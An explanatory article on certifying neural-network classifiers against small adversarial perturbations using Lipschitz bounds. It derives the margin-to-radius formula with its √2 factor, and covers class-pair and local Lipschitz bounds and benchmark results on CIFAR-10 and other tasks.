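# Margin-based robustness certificates from Lipschitz bounds, and the losses that train them

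## What does it mean to certify that a classifier is robust?

An image classifier takes a picture, represented as a list of numbers, and returns one label from a fixed set. Certifying its robustness means proving, for a particular picture, that no sufficiently small change to those numbers can alter the label. One family of certificates uses the classifier's Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast its internal scores can change as the input changes. If the highest score leads by a wide gap, no other score can overtake it within a distance that can be computed from the gap and the constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of networks built around this idea, describes it as the known way to get such a guarantee with the least computation, since it takes a single forward pass, meaning one ordinary evaluation of the network.

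A neural network classifier computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest. Many classifiers then apply the softmax, which exponentiates the logits and rescales them to sum to one so that they can be read as probabilities. This never changes the order of the classes, so Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, leave the softmax out and analyse only the network before it. The logit margin is the highest logit minus the second highest. If a network gives "cat" 4.1, "dog" 2.6 and every other class less than 2.6, the margin is 1.5.

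### Small changes and how to measure them

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) made the need for certificates clear. Szegedy et al. searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign a correctly classified image to a chosen wrong class. The exact search is hard, so they approximated it with a standard numerical optimiser. They succeeded on every network and sample they tried, and the altered images, which they named adversarial examples, were hard to tell from the originals. The change itself is called an adversarial perturbation. Random noise does far less harm: on handwritten digits, noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable still left about half of them correctly classified, while adversarial perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large left none. A network can therefore withstand random noise and still misclassify images very close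 to almost every input.

Two measures of a perturbation's size are standard. If the perturbation δ is a list of d numbers, its ℓ2 norm is its ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), and its ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. An ℓ∞ limit lets an attacker change every number at once, each by a little. An ℓ2 limit restricts the combined size of the changes, which the attacker can spread thinly over the picture or concentrate in one spot.

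Given a norm ‖·‖, a classifier F is locally robust at an input x with radius ε if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. A classifier that uses at least two labels cannot be locally robust at every input, because the property fails at inputs close enough to the decision boundary.

*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends the ℓp threat model as a minimal requirement, because a system that fails against tiny changes is unlikely to withstand larger ones. Critics say the model doesn't describe real attackers. They consider it too weak, because real attackers need not keep to a small ball, and too strong, because it lets the attacker change every number in the input.

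Most published ℓ2 results use the radii 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, and sometimes 1. The size of these radii is easier to judge on an actual picture. Each picture in CIFAR-10, the most common benchmark, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. These are scaled from the usual 0–255 brightness levels to [0, 1], so one level is 1/255. Shifting all 3,072 numbers by t gives a perturbation of length t√3,072, or about 55.4t.

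| ℓ2 radius | As a decimal | Spread evenly over all 3,072 numbers | Spent on one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 0.141 | 0.65 levels each | 36 levels |
| 72/255 | 0.282 | 1.3 levels each | 72 levels |
| 108/255 | 0.424 | 1.9 levels each | 108 levels |
| 1 | 1.000 | 4.6 levels each | all 255 levels |

So a certificate at 36/255 guarantees that the prediction stays the same if every colour value in the picture shifts by about two thirds of one brightness level, or if one colour value of one pixel changes by 36 levels. In a larger picture, the same radius allows a smaller even shift. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for the ImageNet benchmark, a radius of 1 allows a shift of about 0.66 levels per colour value.

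The figure of 36/255 comes from *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018), which chose an ℓ2 ball with roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255. Its conversion formula, ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞, yields 36/255 only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels; with all 3,072 numbers it yields about 62/255. A certificate at 36/255 does not cover the whole ℓ∞ ball, because shifting every number by 2/255 produces a perturbation of ℓ2 length about 111/255, three times the certified radius. People still use 36/255 by convention so that they can compare results. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes it as the usual radius for Lipschitz methods, and 1 as the usual radius for randomized smoothing, a rival technique that takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input.

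### Testing by attack, proving by certificate

The obvious way to check a classifier's robustness is to attack it and count the inputs it still classifies correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard baseline, repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the classifier's error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed ball. AutoAttack, a common benchmark, combines four attacks. A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed one leaves the question open because a better search might have succeeded. Accuracy under attack is therefore an upper bound on the classifier's true robust accuracy, and stronger attacks can only lower it, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) notes. Tsuzuku and colleagues recall that soon after one leading conference announced its accepted papers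 for 2018, other researchers showed that many of the defences in those papers did not adequately protect their networks.

A certifier takes an input and a radius and answers yes only if it has a proof of local robustness. It is sound if every yes is correct, and complete if every no comes with an actual adversarial example. Complete certification is NP-complete for networks with the ReLU activation (which replaces negative numbers with zero), so its worst-case running time appears to grow exponentially with network size. Lipschitz certifiers give up completeness for speed, so a no may mean either that an adversarial example exists or that the bound was too loose to rule one out.

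This leaves four quantities, each a share of the test pictures. Clean accuracy counts the unperturbed pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy at radius ε counts those that it gets right and on which it is locally robust, and for large networks nobody can compute it exactly. Accuracy under attack sits above it. Certified accuracy, which counts pictures both correctly classified and certified at ε, sits below it. (Papers often write CRA or VRA for this last one.)

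A classifier's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports both for CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. A conventionally trained network had 85.7% clean accuracy, 31.9% accuracy under PGD and 0.0% certified accuracy from the paper's Lipschitz bound, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 0% to 31.9%. A network trained for certification had 77.0% clean accuracy, 69.2% under attack and 58.4% certified, which narrows the range to about eleven points. Later networks have well exceeded these figures, but training for the certificate still narrows the range and lowers clean accuracy somewhat.

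Certified accuracy also gives a guarantee about pictures that an attacker has already altered. Mangal and colleagues prove that the classifier's expected accuracy on inputs perturbed within the radius, by any attack, is at least its certified accuracy on the originals. They assume that a picture's true label does not change within the radius, and that pictures with different true labels lie at least twice the radius apart. The theorem concerns the whole distribution of pictures, so certified accuracy measured on a finite benchmark is subject to sampling error. For the 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, limits this error to about 1.4 percentage points with 95% confidence.

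A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network mistakes a cat for a dog by a large margin, the certificate guarantees the same mistake throughout the neighbourhood. Brau and colleagues point out that certifying correctness would require access to the true label at the moment of prediction, which no current method has. Certified accuracy can account for correctness only because test pictures come with labels. In deployment, the user gets only a prediction and a radius. These are still useful against an attacker. If the received picture is certified at ε and the attacker changed it by no more than ε, the network would have given the unaltered original the same label, right or wrong.

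Robustness and certifiability also do not imply one another. Brau and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier. It is trivial to certify because the distance from an input to its decision boundary has an exact formula, but the certified radii are tiny if its margins are small. Conversely, a network may be very hard to fool even though nobody has a practical way to prove it.

### The Lipschitz constant and how to bound it

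A function f has Lipschitz constant L if L is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′.

For a function of one variable, the Lipschitz constant L is the steepest slope anywhere on its graph. It depends on the norms used, so the same network has different constants in ℓ2 and ℓ∞; the rest of this passage uses ℓ2. The inequality applies to the logits, which vary continuously and can satisfy it with a finite L, rather than to the predicted label, which jumps at decision boundaries. Any upper bound on L gives a valid certificate, but a loose one gives a smaller certified radius, because the radius comes from dividing the margin by the bound.

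Neural networks alternate linear layers, which multiply by a weight matrix W, with nonlinear activations. The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is the spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the largest factor by which W can stretch any vector and equals the largest singular value of W. Adding a fixed offset to the output doesn't change this constant, because the offset cancels when one output is subtracted from another. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1, because replacing negative numbers with zero never moves two inputs further apart.

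These pieces combine by a simple rule. If one function stretches distances by at most L₁ and the next by at most L₂, the two in sequence stretch them by at most L₁L₂. Applied through all K layers, this gives the product bound:

Lip(f) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

Szegedy and colleagues already used it in 2013, computing bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight main layers of the image network AlexNet. Each is modest, but their product is about 793,000. Dividing a logit margin of 10 by that product gives a certified radius close to zero. The researchers noted that a small bound guarantees that no adversarial examples exist within the corresponding distance, but a large bound does not show that any exist.

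The bound can be far too large because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the opposite, each has spectral norm 2, so the product bound is 4. But together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Tsuzuku and colleagues measured the effect on a small conventionally trained network and found a bound about forty times the steepest slope they could locate. Their search may have missed steeper places, so the true overestimate could be smaller than that, but it is clearly not small.

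Power iteration estimates a layer's spectral norm ‖W‖ without writing out its matrix W. This matters for convolutional layers, the usual kind in image networks, which are linear maps that apply the same small filter everywhere. With 64 channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the full matrix would have over four billion entries. Power iteration starts from a random vector u. Each round scales u to length 1, then applies the layer and its transpose. This amplifies the most-stretched direction relative to the others, so u turns towards that direction, and the length of Wu, measured when u has length 1, approaches ‖W‖. For a matrix that doubles one coordinate and leaves the other unchanged, starting from an equal mix of the two gives successive estimates of 1.58, 1.96 and 2.00.

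The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early gives too small a constant and hence too large a radius, which is unsafe. During training a rough value is good enough, so Tsuzuku and colleagues run one round per training step, which takes about as much computation as adding one more image to the batch. Leino and colleagues similarly carry the vector over from step to step. For the final certificate they run the method to convergence, once, since the weights no longer change.

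Much of the field skips the measuring and builds networks whose constant is at most 1 by design, known as 1-Lipschitz networks. The number 1 itself is a convenience, since dividing all logits by a constant shrinks the margin and the Lipschitz constant alike. The usual ingredient is an orthogonal matrix, one with WᵀW = I, which preserves the length of every vector. It therefore has spectral norm exactly 1, and a chain of orthogonal layers has no stretching for the product bound to overcount. Brau and colleagues sort the constructions by where the constraint enters:

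- A penalty in the training loss, such as the squared size of WᵀW − I, pulls the weights towards orthogonality. It competes with the classification objective, so the weights end up only near the target and the constant still needs checking.
- A parameterization lets training adjust free parameters θ and computes the weights from them by a formula that always gives a valid matrix. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm is one such formula, and the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always orthogonal, is another. The network has to evaluate the formula throughout training.
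- Optimisation on orthogonal matrices starts from an orthogonal W and changes the update rule, so that each step follows the curved surface of orthogonal matrices and does not leave it in a straight line.

Hu and colleagues scaled the last approach to networks with one to two billion parameters. Their update uses a truncated series for the matrix exponential, so small errors build up. Once per pass through the training data, they correct these errors by replacing each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

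## How does a Lipschitz constant turn a logit margin into a certified radius?

Take a network F whose Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is at most L, and an input x on which its three logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0. The first class wins with a logit margin M of 1.5. The certified radius is

R = M / (√2 · L),

which for L = 1 is 1.5/1.414, or about 1.06. No perturbation shorter than that can change the prediction.

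### The proof, and the source of the √2

Let y be the predicted class, j any other class, and e_i the vector with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. The lead of y over j, F_y(x) − F_j(x), is then the dot product (e_y − e_j) · F(x). Suppose the input moves from x to x + δ.

1. The lead changes by exactly (e_y − e_j) · (F(x + δ) − F(x)).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the lead changes by at most ‖e_y − e_j‖₂ · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂.
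3. The vector e_y − e_j holds one 1, one −1 and otherwise zeros, so its length is √(1² + (−1)²) = √2.
4. By the Lipschitz condition, ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ is at most L · ‖δ‖₂.

After the perturbation, the lead is therefore at least

F_y(x) − F_j(x) − √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂,

which is positive whenever ‖δ‖₂ < (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (√2 · L). The runner-up has the smallest gap to close, so it sets the radius. In the example the third class trails by 3.0 and cannot catch up within 2.12. To certify a fixed radius ε, a program checks that M > √2 · L · ε. The inequality is strict because at equality the top two logits could tie.

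L bounds the length of the whole vector of logit changes, so the top logit and the runner-up cannot both move by the full L · ‖δ‖₂. The margin shrinks most when the change is split equally between them, with the top logit falling and the runner-up rising, which gives the factor √2. At a distance of 1.06 with L = 1, the change (−0.75, +0.75, 0) is as large as the bound allows and brings both logits to 3.25. Bounding each logit separately would give a factor of 2 instead and reduce the certified radius to 0.75.

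The factor of 2 is correct when every class has its own separate 1-Lipschitz network, because each logit can then change independently of the others. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019) applies it to models that Qian and Wegman built this way. One of them had 79.15% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 72.07% under a PGD attack, but a certified accuracy of 44.46%. A single network with a shared Lipschitz constant had 72.16% clean accuracy, 64.12% under attack and 58.26% certified. The factor explains only part of the difference, since Qian and Wegman designed their models to withstand attacks rather than to have high certified accuracy.

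The Lipschitz constant matters as much as the margin. If the example network has L = 10 instead of 1, its certified radius shrinks to about 0.106, so the prediction can't be certified at the standard radius of 36/255 (about 0.141). With these logits, L must be under about 7.5 to certify a radius of 36/255 and under about 1.06 to certify a radius of 1.

Brau and colleagues use one CIFAR-10 picture to show that a margin can mislead when the Lipschitz constant is unknown. A conventional 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on the picture, but the margin fell to zero at a distance of about 0.07. It therefore fell by an average of roughly 146 per unit of distance, so the network's L must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network certified a radius of about 0.24 on the same picture, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

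### Other norms, and classifiers with two classes

The proof uses the ℓ2 norm only in steps 2 and 3. For a general ℓp norm, ‖z‖_p = (Σ|zᵢ|^p)^(1/p), Hölder's inequality takes the place of Cauchy–Schwarz. It states that |a · b| ≤ ‖a‖_q · ‖b‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Since ‖e_y − e_j‖_q = (1 + 1)^(1/q) = 2^(1/q), the certified radius becomes

R = M / (2^(1/q) · L),

with L now measured in ℓp for both inputs and logits.

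| Norm | Factor 2^(1/q) | Limit on the logit changes | Radius for M = 1.5, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1 | Their absolute values sum to at most L‖δ‖₁ | 1.50 |
| ℓ2 | √2 | Their combined length is at most L‖δ‖₂ | 1.06 |
| ℓ∞ | 2 | Each is at most L‖δ‖∞ | 0.75 |

The three radii are not comparable, because each is measured in a different norm and the same network has a different L in each. Networks built for ℓ∞ also have problems that go well beyond this factor.

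The norm on the inputs need not match the norm on the logits. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) defines Lipschitz constants from one norm to another for use in certification. The radius holds in the input norm, and the logit norm determines the factor that divides the margin. For example, separate 1-Lipschitz networks for each class together have a constant of 1 from ℓ2 inputs to ℓ∞ logits, so their factor is 2 even though the radius is an ℓ2 distance.

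With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, and its sign gives the label. To change the label, the score must reach zero, which is a change of |f(x)|. A score with Lipschitz constant L cannot change that much within a distance shorter than

R = |f(x)| / L.

There is no √2 here because L is already the Lipschitz constant of the quantity that decides the label. The two formulas agree because, if f is the difference between two logits of a network, its constant is at most √2 times the network's, by step 3. The difference sometimes has a smaller constant, which class-pair bounds use to certify a larger radius.

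### From a bound on the network to a radius for each input

The product bound that Szegedy and colleagues computed in 2013 describes the whole network. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) gave what they called the first formal guarantees for individual inputs. Their certified radius has the logit margin over each other class in the numerator.

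The proof uses the straight line from x to x + δ. The change in the lead F_y − F_j along that line is the integral of its slope. By Hölder's inequality, the slope is at most ‖δ‖_p times the q-norm of the gradient ∇F_y − ∇F_j (the vector of rates at which the lead changes with each input number). For the label to change to j, the lead must shrink to zero, so ‖δ‖_p must be at least the lead at x divided by the largest q-norm of this gradient along the line.

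Hein and Andriushchenko take that largest norm only over a ball of radius R₀ around x, so they cap the guarantee at R₀. A larger ball allows a larger guarantee but may include points where the gradient is larger, so the theorem uses whichever R₀ gives the best result. On a convex domain, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function with a single output equals its largest gradient norm, a standard fact that Luo and colleagues state for ℓ2. If only the network's overall Lipschitz constant L is known, the gradient of the lead has a norm of at most √2 · L, and the theorem gives M/(√2 · L).

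They could evaluate their bound only for kernel methods (classifiers that compare an input with stored training examples) and for networks with one hidden layer. The amount of computation grows rapidly with more layers, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network separately.

In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues replaced the local search with one global Lipschitz constant L. They proved (Proposition 1) that if the logit margin M satisfies M ≥ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂, the true class still has at least as high a logit as any other after the perturbation δ. The proof bounds the drop a₁ in the true class's logit and the rise a₂ in the highest other logit by maximising |a₁| + |a₂| subject to a₁² + a₂² ≤ L²‖δ‖₂², which gives √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂. Avoiding a separate calculation for each input let them certify a 16-layer residual network, the largest network certified at the time as far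 as they knew.

### Why the true distance can be larger

The certified radius is a lower bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary, and two artificial networks show how tight or loose it can be. The first outputs its three input numbers unchanged, so L = 1, and the input (4.0, 2.5, 1.0) produces the example's logits. The nearest tie is at (3.25, 3.25, 1.0), which is 1.06 away, the same as the certified radius. No formula based only on the logits and L can therefore certify a radius larger than M/(√2 · L). The second network outputs 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 for every input. It also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = 1, so the formula again gives 1.06, even though no change to the input can change the label.

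For real networks, Tsuzuku and colleagues split the shortfall in the certified radius into three factors. The computed L may exceed the true global constant, the global constant may exceed the steepest slope near the particular input, and the margin may not fall at that steepest rate all the way to the boundary. On their small conventionally trained network, they put these factors at roughly 40, 1.13 and 1.82, or about 82 in all. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median perturbation that fooled the network was 0.97. After training with a loss that rewards large certified radii, the factors dropped to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15. By these estimates, nearly all of the original shortfall came from the computed constant, and training removed most of it.

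The second part is small in those measurements, but it could matter more for an ideal classifier. Hein and Andriushchenko expect such a classifier to be almost constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between them. The transitions would set the global Lipschitz constant and shrink the certified radius even at inputs far from them. Local Lipschitz bounds address this problem.

### When the radius equals the distance

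In the two-class case, if f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius is |f(x)|. This radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary if f changes by 1 per unit of distance all along the shortest path to the boundary, and is smaller than the true distance if f changes more slowly anywhere on that path.

The signed distance function does this by definition. For an input with a positive label, its value is the distance to the nearest input with a negative label. For an input with a negative label, its value is minus the distance to the nearest positive one. Its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) includes a short proof that the function is 1-Lipschitz, which goes as follows for two inputs u and v:

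- If u and v have the same label, let z be the closest input to v with the other label. The distance from u to z is at most ‖u − v‖ plus the distance from v to z, so u's distance to the other class exceeds v's by at most ‖u − v‖. Swapping u and v gives the same limit in the other direction.
- If they have different labels, the segment between them crosses the boundary at some point w. The two signed distances have opposite signs, and their sizes are at most ‖u − w‖ and ‖w − v‖. These lengths add up to ‖u − v‖, so the values differ by no more than that.

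This construction works for any two-class classifier whose two regions have well-defined nearest points. *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) applies it to the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error for a given data distribution. The result is a 1-Lipschitz score with the same error and exact certificates, and no classifier with that error has better certificates. So a two-class classifier can have a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. This is only an existence result, since in practice nobody knows the Bayes classifier and a network has to learn its boundary from examples.

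Researchers have tried to build signed-distance classifiers, networks whose score equals the signed distance from the input to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues explain that a smooth score equals this distance near the boundary if its gradient has length exactly 1 throughout an open region containing the boundary. There, the certified radius is the size of the smallest adversarial perturbation. In an ordinary 1-Lipschitz network, the gradient's length is only guaranteed to be at most 1.

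### Text and pixel-by-pixel labels

The argument needs only a distance between inputs and a limit on how fast the lead changes with that distance, so it also works for text. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one string into another. The network represents text as a sequence of vectors, so the paper measures distances between these sequences with an extension of the edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector adds its norm to the distance. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a limit G on how much the lead can change per edit. The radius is the lead divided by G, rounded down, so a lead of 1.5 with G = 1 certifies one edit. On AG-News, a news-topic dataset, the best network had 74.80% clean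 accuracy and certified 38.80% of the test texts at one edit and 13.93% at two. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.07% were actually robust at one edit, so the certificate missed over a third of the robust texts, but it took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 29 for trying every edit. The tested networks had a single convolutional layer, and the method does not cover transformers, the architecture behind current language models.

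Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so each pixel has its own margin and radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) also bounds how many pixels a single perturbation can flip. The Lipschitz constant limits the combined change in all the pixels' logits, so if an ℓ2 perturbation of length ε flips some pixels, their squared radii sum to at most ε². If every pixel had a radius of 0.1, a perturbation of length 0.5 could flip at most 25 of them. In general, the method adds up the squared radii, smallest first, until they reach ε². On 1024 × 1024 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, it certified 81.80% pixel accuracy at ε = 0.1 in about 0.1 seconds per picture, while randomized smoothing reached 83.13% in about 62 seconds. At ε = 0.17 the gap widened, with 77.34% for the Lipschitz method and 84.84%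 for smoothing. Both values of ε are tiny for pictures this large. Spread evenly over the three colour values of every pixel, a perturbation of length 0.1 changes each value by about 0.014 of a brightness level.

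## How much do class-pair and local Lipschitz bounds enlarge the radius?

The certificate R = M/(√2 · L) applies one constant L to every pair of classes and every input, and each simplification can shrink the radius. The lead of "cat" over "dog" may change more slowly than L allows, which a class-pair bound corrects for with almost no extra computation. The network may also be flatter around one picture than around another. A local bound corrects for this but takes far more computation.

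### A separate constant for each pair of classes

In most classifiers the last layer is linear. It takes the list of features h(x) that the earlier layers compute and gives class i the logit w_i · h(x) + b_i, where w_i is row i of the weight matrix W and b_i is a fixed number. The lead of class y over class j is therefore

F_y(x) − F_j(x) = (w_y − w_j) · h(x) + b_y − b_j.

Let L_sub be a Lipschitz bound for the layers before the last one. A perturbation δ moves the features by at most L_sub · ‖δ‖₂, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ · L_sub · ‖δ‖₂. Class j cannot overtake y within

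R_j = (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / (L_sub · ‖w_y − w_j‖₂),

and the certified radius is the smallest R_j over all rival classes. This is Proposition 2 of Tsuzuku and colleagues.

The pair bound is never worse than the global one if L is the usual product ‖W‖ · L_sub. Since w_y − w_j = Wᵀ(e_y − e_j) and e_y − e_j has length √2, ‖w_y − w_j‖₂ is at most √2 · ‖W‖. If another method gives a smaller L for the whole network, the global formula may give a larger radius. Both radii are valid, so a certifier can use the larger.

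Suppose two classes have rows of length 1 with cosine 0.5, and L_sub is 1. Then ‖w_y − w_j‖² = 1 + 1 − 2 · 0.5 = 1, so the pair constant is 1. The matrix made of these two rows has spectral norm √1.5, or about 1.22, so the global constant is √2 · 1.22 ≈ 1.73. With a lead of 1.5, the pair bound certifies a radius of 1.5 and the global bound certifies 0.87. The global bound is looser because it uses the most that W can stretch any direction, and W stretches w_y + w_j the most. Moving the features in that direction raises both logits equally and leaves the lead unchanged.

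| Cosine between two unit rows | Each logit bounded separately, ‖w_y‖ + ‖w_j‖ | Global bound, √2 · ‖W‖ | Pair bound, ‖w_y − w_j‖ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 0.45 |

With two classes, the pair bound helps when the rows point in similar directions. With more classes it helps more often, because one long row raises ‖W‖, which the global bound uses for every pair. If a third class has a row of length 3 at right angles to the other two, the global constant rises to 4.24, while the constant for the first two classes stays at 1.

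When two rows are nearly alike, their pair constant is small, but the lead between their classes also tends to be small, so a small pair constant doesn't by itself imply robustness. R_j is the distance in feature space from h(x) to the plane where the two logits tie, divided by L_sub. For a linear last layer that distance is exact, so any remaining looseness comes from the earlier layers.

With class-pair constants, the runner-up may not set the radius. Take logits of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0 again, and suppose the pair constant is 1 for the second class and 2.5 for the third. The second class gives a radius of 1.5/1 = 1.5 and the third gives 3.0/2.5 = 1.2, so the certified radius is 1.2. A certifier therefore has to check every other class, but the constants depend only on the weights, so it can compute them once.

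Leino and colleagues define the same idea for any network, even one without a linear last layer. Their margin Lipschitz constant K*_ij bounds how fast the difference between logits i and j can change. Prediction j is certified at radius ε if F_j(x) exceeds F_i(x) + ε · K*_ij for every other class i. Their simpler formula replaces K*_ij with K_i + K_j, the sum of the two logits' separate Lipschitz constants, which is the second column of the table.

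Pair constants also changed how people build 1-Lipschitz networks. If the last layer is orthogonal like the others, its rows are at right angles and every pair constant is √2, so using pair constants does not enlarge the radius. Singla, Singla and Feizi dropped this requirement for the last layer in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* and only scaled each row to length 1, which is called last-layer normalisation. The rows can then point in any direction, and the certificate divides each lead by the actual ‖w_y − w_j‖, which lies between 0 and 2. This matters more with many classes, since a network with fewer features than classes cannot have orthogonal rows.

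None of this reduces L_sub, which in a deep network is the product of many layers' norms. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already used Proposition 2 to compute the tiny certified radii of their conventionally trained network.

### Bounds that hold near one input

The Lipschitz bound used to certify radius ε only has to hold within ε of the input. Computing the exact local Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, and methods that approximate it closely with semidefinite or integer programming work on small networks after training. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, looked for a bound efficient enough to compute at every training step.

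If a ReLU's input stays negative throughout the ε-ball around an image, the neuron outputs zero everywhere in the ball, so a local Lipschitz bound can omit its row in the preceding weight matrix and its column in the following one. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the product of the reduced matrices' norms is at most the global product bound.

An ordinary ReLU is constant only on one side. Huang and colleagues therefore clip it at an upper threshold θ, learned separately for each neuron, so that a neuron whose input stays above θ is constant too. Their own toy network shows why this matters. It has two 3 × 3 layers that multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, each followed by a ReLU clipped at 1, and a last layer that adds the results up. The global bound is 3 · 3 · √3 ≈ 15.6. For the input (1, −1, 0) and ε = 0.1:

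- The first neuron receives something between 2.7 and 3.3, which is above the threshold, so it always outputs 1.
- The second receives something between −2.2 and −1.8 and always outputs 0.
- The third receives something between −0.1 and 0.1, so its output can vary.

The same happens in the second layer, so only the third coordinate is left. It has a factor of 1 in each matrix, so the local bound is 1. With ordinary ReLUs, the first neuron would also vary, and the bound would be 3 · 3 · √2 ≈ 12.7, hardly better than the global one.

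During training, the algorithm does the following for each batch:

1. It pushes a box, meaning an interval for every neuron, through the network to find out what each neuron can receive within the ε-ball.
2. It marks the neurons whose output can vary.
3. It runs power iteration on each layer with the constant rows and columns masked out. The starting vector is the one it saved for the same picture and layer in the previous pass through the data.
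4. It multiplies the norms to get a local bound for that picture, computes the worst logits this bound allows, and updates the weights to classify those correctly.

An optional extra loss pushes neurons towards being constant. On Tiny-ImageNet, a benchmark with 200 classes, giving this loss a small weight raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, but a weight ten times as large lowered it to 19.8%. The CIFAR-10 networks were trained without it.

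The local bound is valid only inside the ball of radius ε for which the algorithm computed the boxes. It can't certify a radius beyond ε, however large the margin, but it can certify more images at ε. The CIFAR-10 results below are for ε = 36/255 and a network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers. Box constraint propagation, which Lee, Lee and Park published in 2020, already used boxes to limit the worst logits but kept the global constant for the rest of the calculation. The MinMax activation takes numbers in pairs and outputs the larger and the smaller, so it discards nothing.

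| Training method | Activation | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leino and colleagues, global bound | ReLU | 70.7% | 63.8% | 49.3% |
| The same with the local bound | clipped ReLU | 76.4% | 69.2% | 51.3% |
| Box constraint propagation | ReLU | 65.7% | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| The same with the local bound | clipped ReLU | 70.7% | 64.8% | 54.3% |
| Leino and colleagues, global bound | MinMax | 77.0% | 69.2% | 58.4% |
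| Box constraint propagation with the local bound | clipped MinMax | 77.4% | 70.4% | 60.7% |

The gains in certified accuracy are two to three points, and clean accuracy rises by five or more in the ReLU networks. The figures are the best of three training runs. For the network at 54.3%, the average was 54.0% and the standard deviation was 0.6, so the gain over 51.3% is much larger than the variation between runs. The first comparison slightly overstates the local bound's advantage, because Leino and colleagues also trained a ReLU network with a different loss and got 51.0% certified accuracy. That network had only 67.9% clean accuracy, though, so the local bound still gave much better clean accuracy at about the same certified accuracy.

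Most of the benefit of the local Lipschitz bound comes from training with it. When Huang and colleagues applied it to a finished network trained by box constraint propagation, certified accuracy rose from 51.3% to 51.8%. In a network trained with the local bound, the global bound certified 51.0% of the test images and the local bound 54.3%. Even in that network the two Lipschitz constants are close, at 7.89 globally and 6.68 on average locally. The local method can delete more than 45% of the rows and columns of the weight matrices, but a matrix's spectral norm drops only if the deleted ones contribute to the direction it stretches most.

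The extra computation is considerable. One pass through the CIFAR-10 training data took 69.8 seconds, against 26.0 for box constraint propagation and 6.5 for the global method of Leino and colleagues. Storing a starting vector for every image and layer also takes memory. With random starting vectors instead, certified accuracy fell to 0.5% with two rounds of power iteration and recovered to 51.6% with ten.

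At test time, the local method has to run power iteration separately for each image, which took 137 iterations on average for the second-to-last layer. Huang and colleagues skip images that the global bound certifies or on which an attack fools the model, leaving 13.8% of the test set. Certifying all of CIFAR-10 then takes about seven minutes.

### How loose the bounds are

Tighter bounds can enlarge the radius only as far as the existing bounds are loose, and two groups have tried to measure how loose they are. Tsuzuku and colleagues split the shortfall in their conventionally trained network's certified radius into three factors. An exact local Lipschitz constant for every input would remove the first two, about 40 and 1.13, and raise the median certified radius to about 0.54, a little over half the distance at which their attack succeeded.

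These factors rest on a weak search. The estimate of local steepness is the largest gradient found after adding random noise to each input 100 times. The estimate of the global constant is the largest of these local estimates, so it misses steep regions far from any image, which lowers the 1.13. The network had only two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

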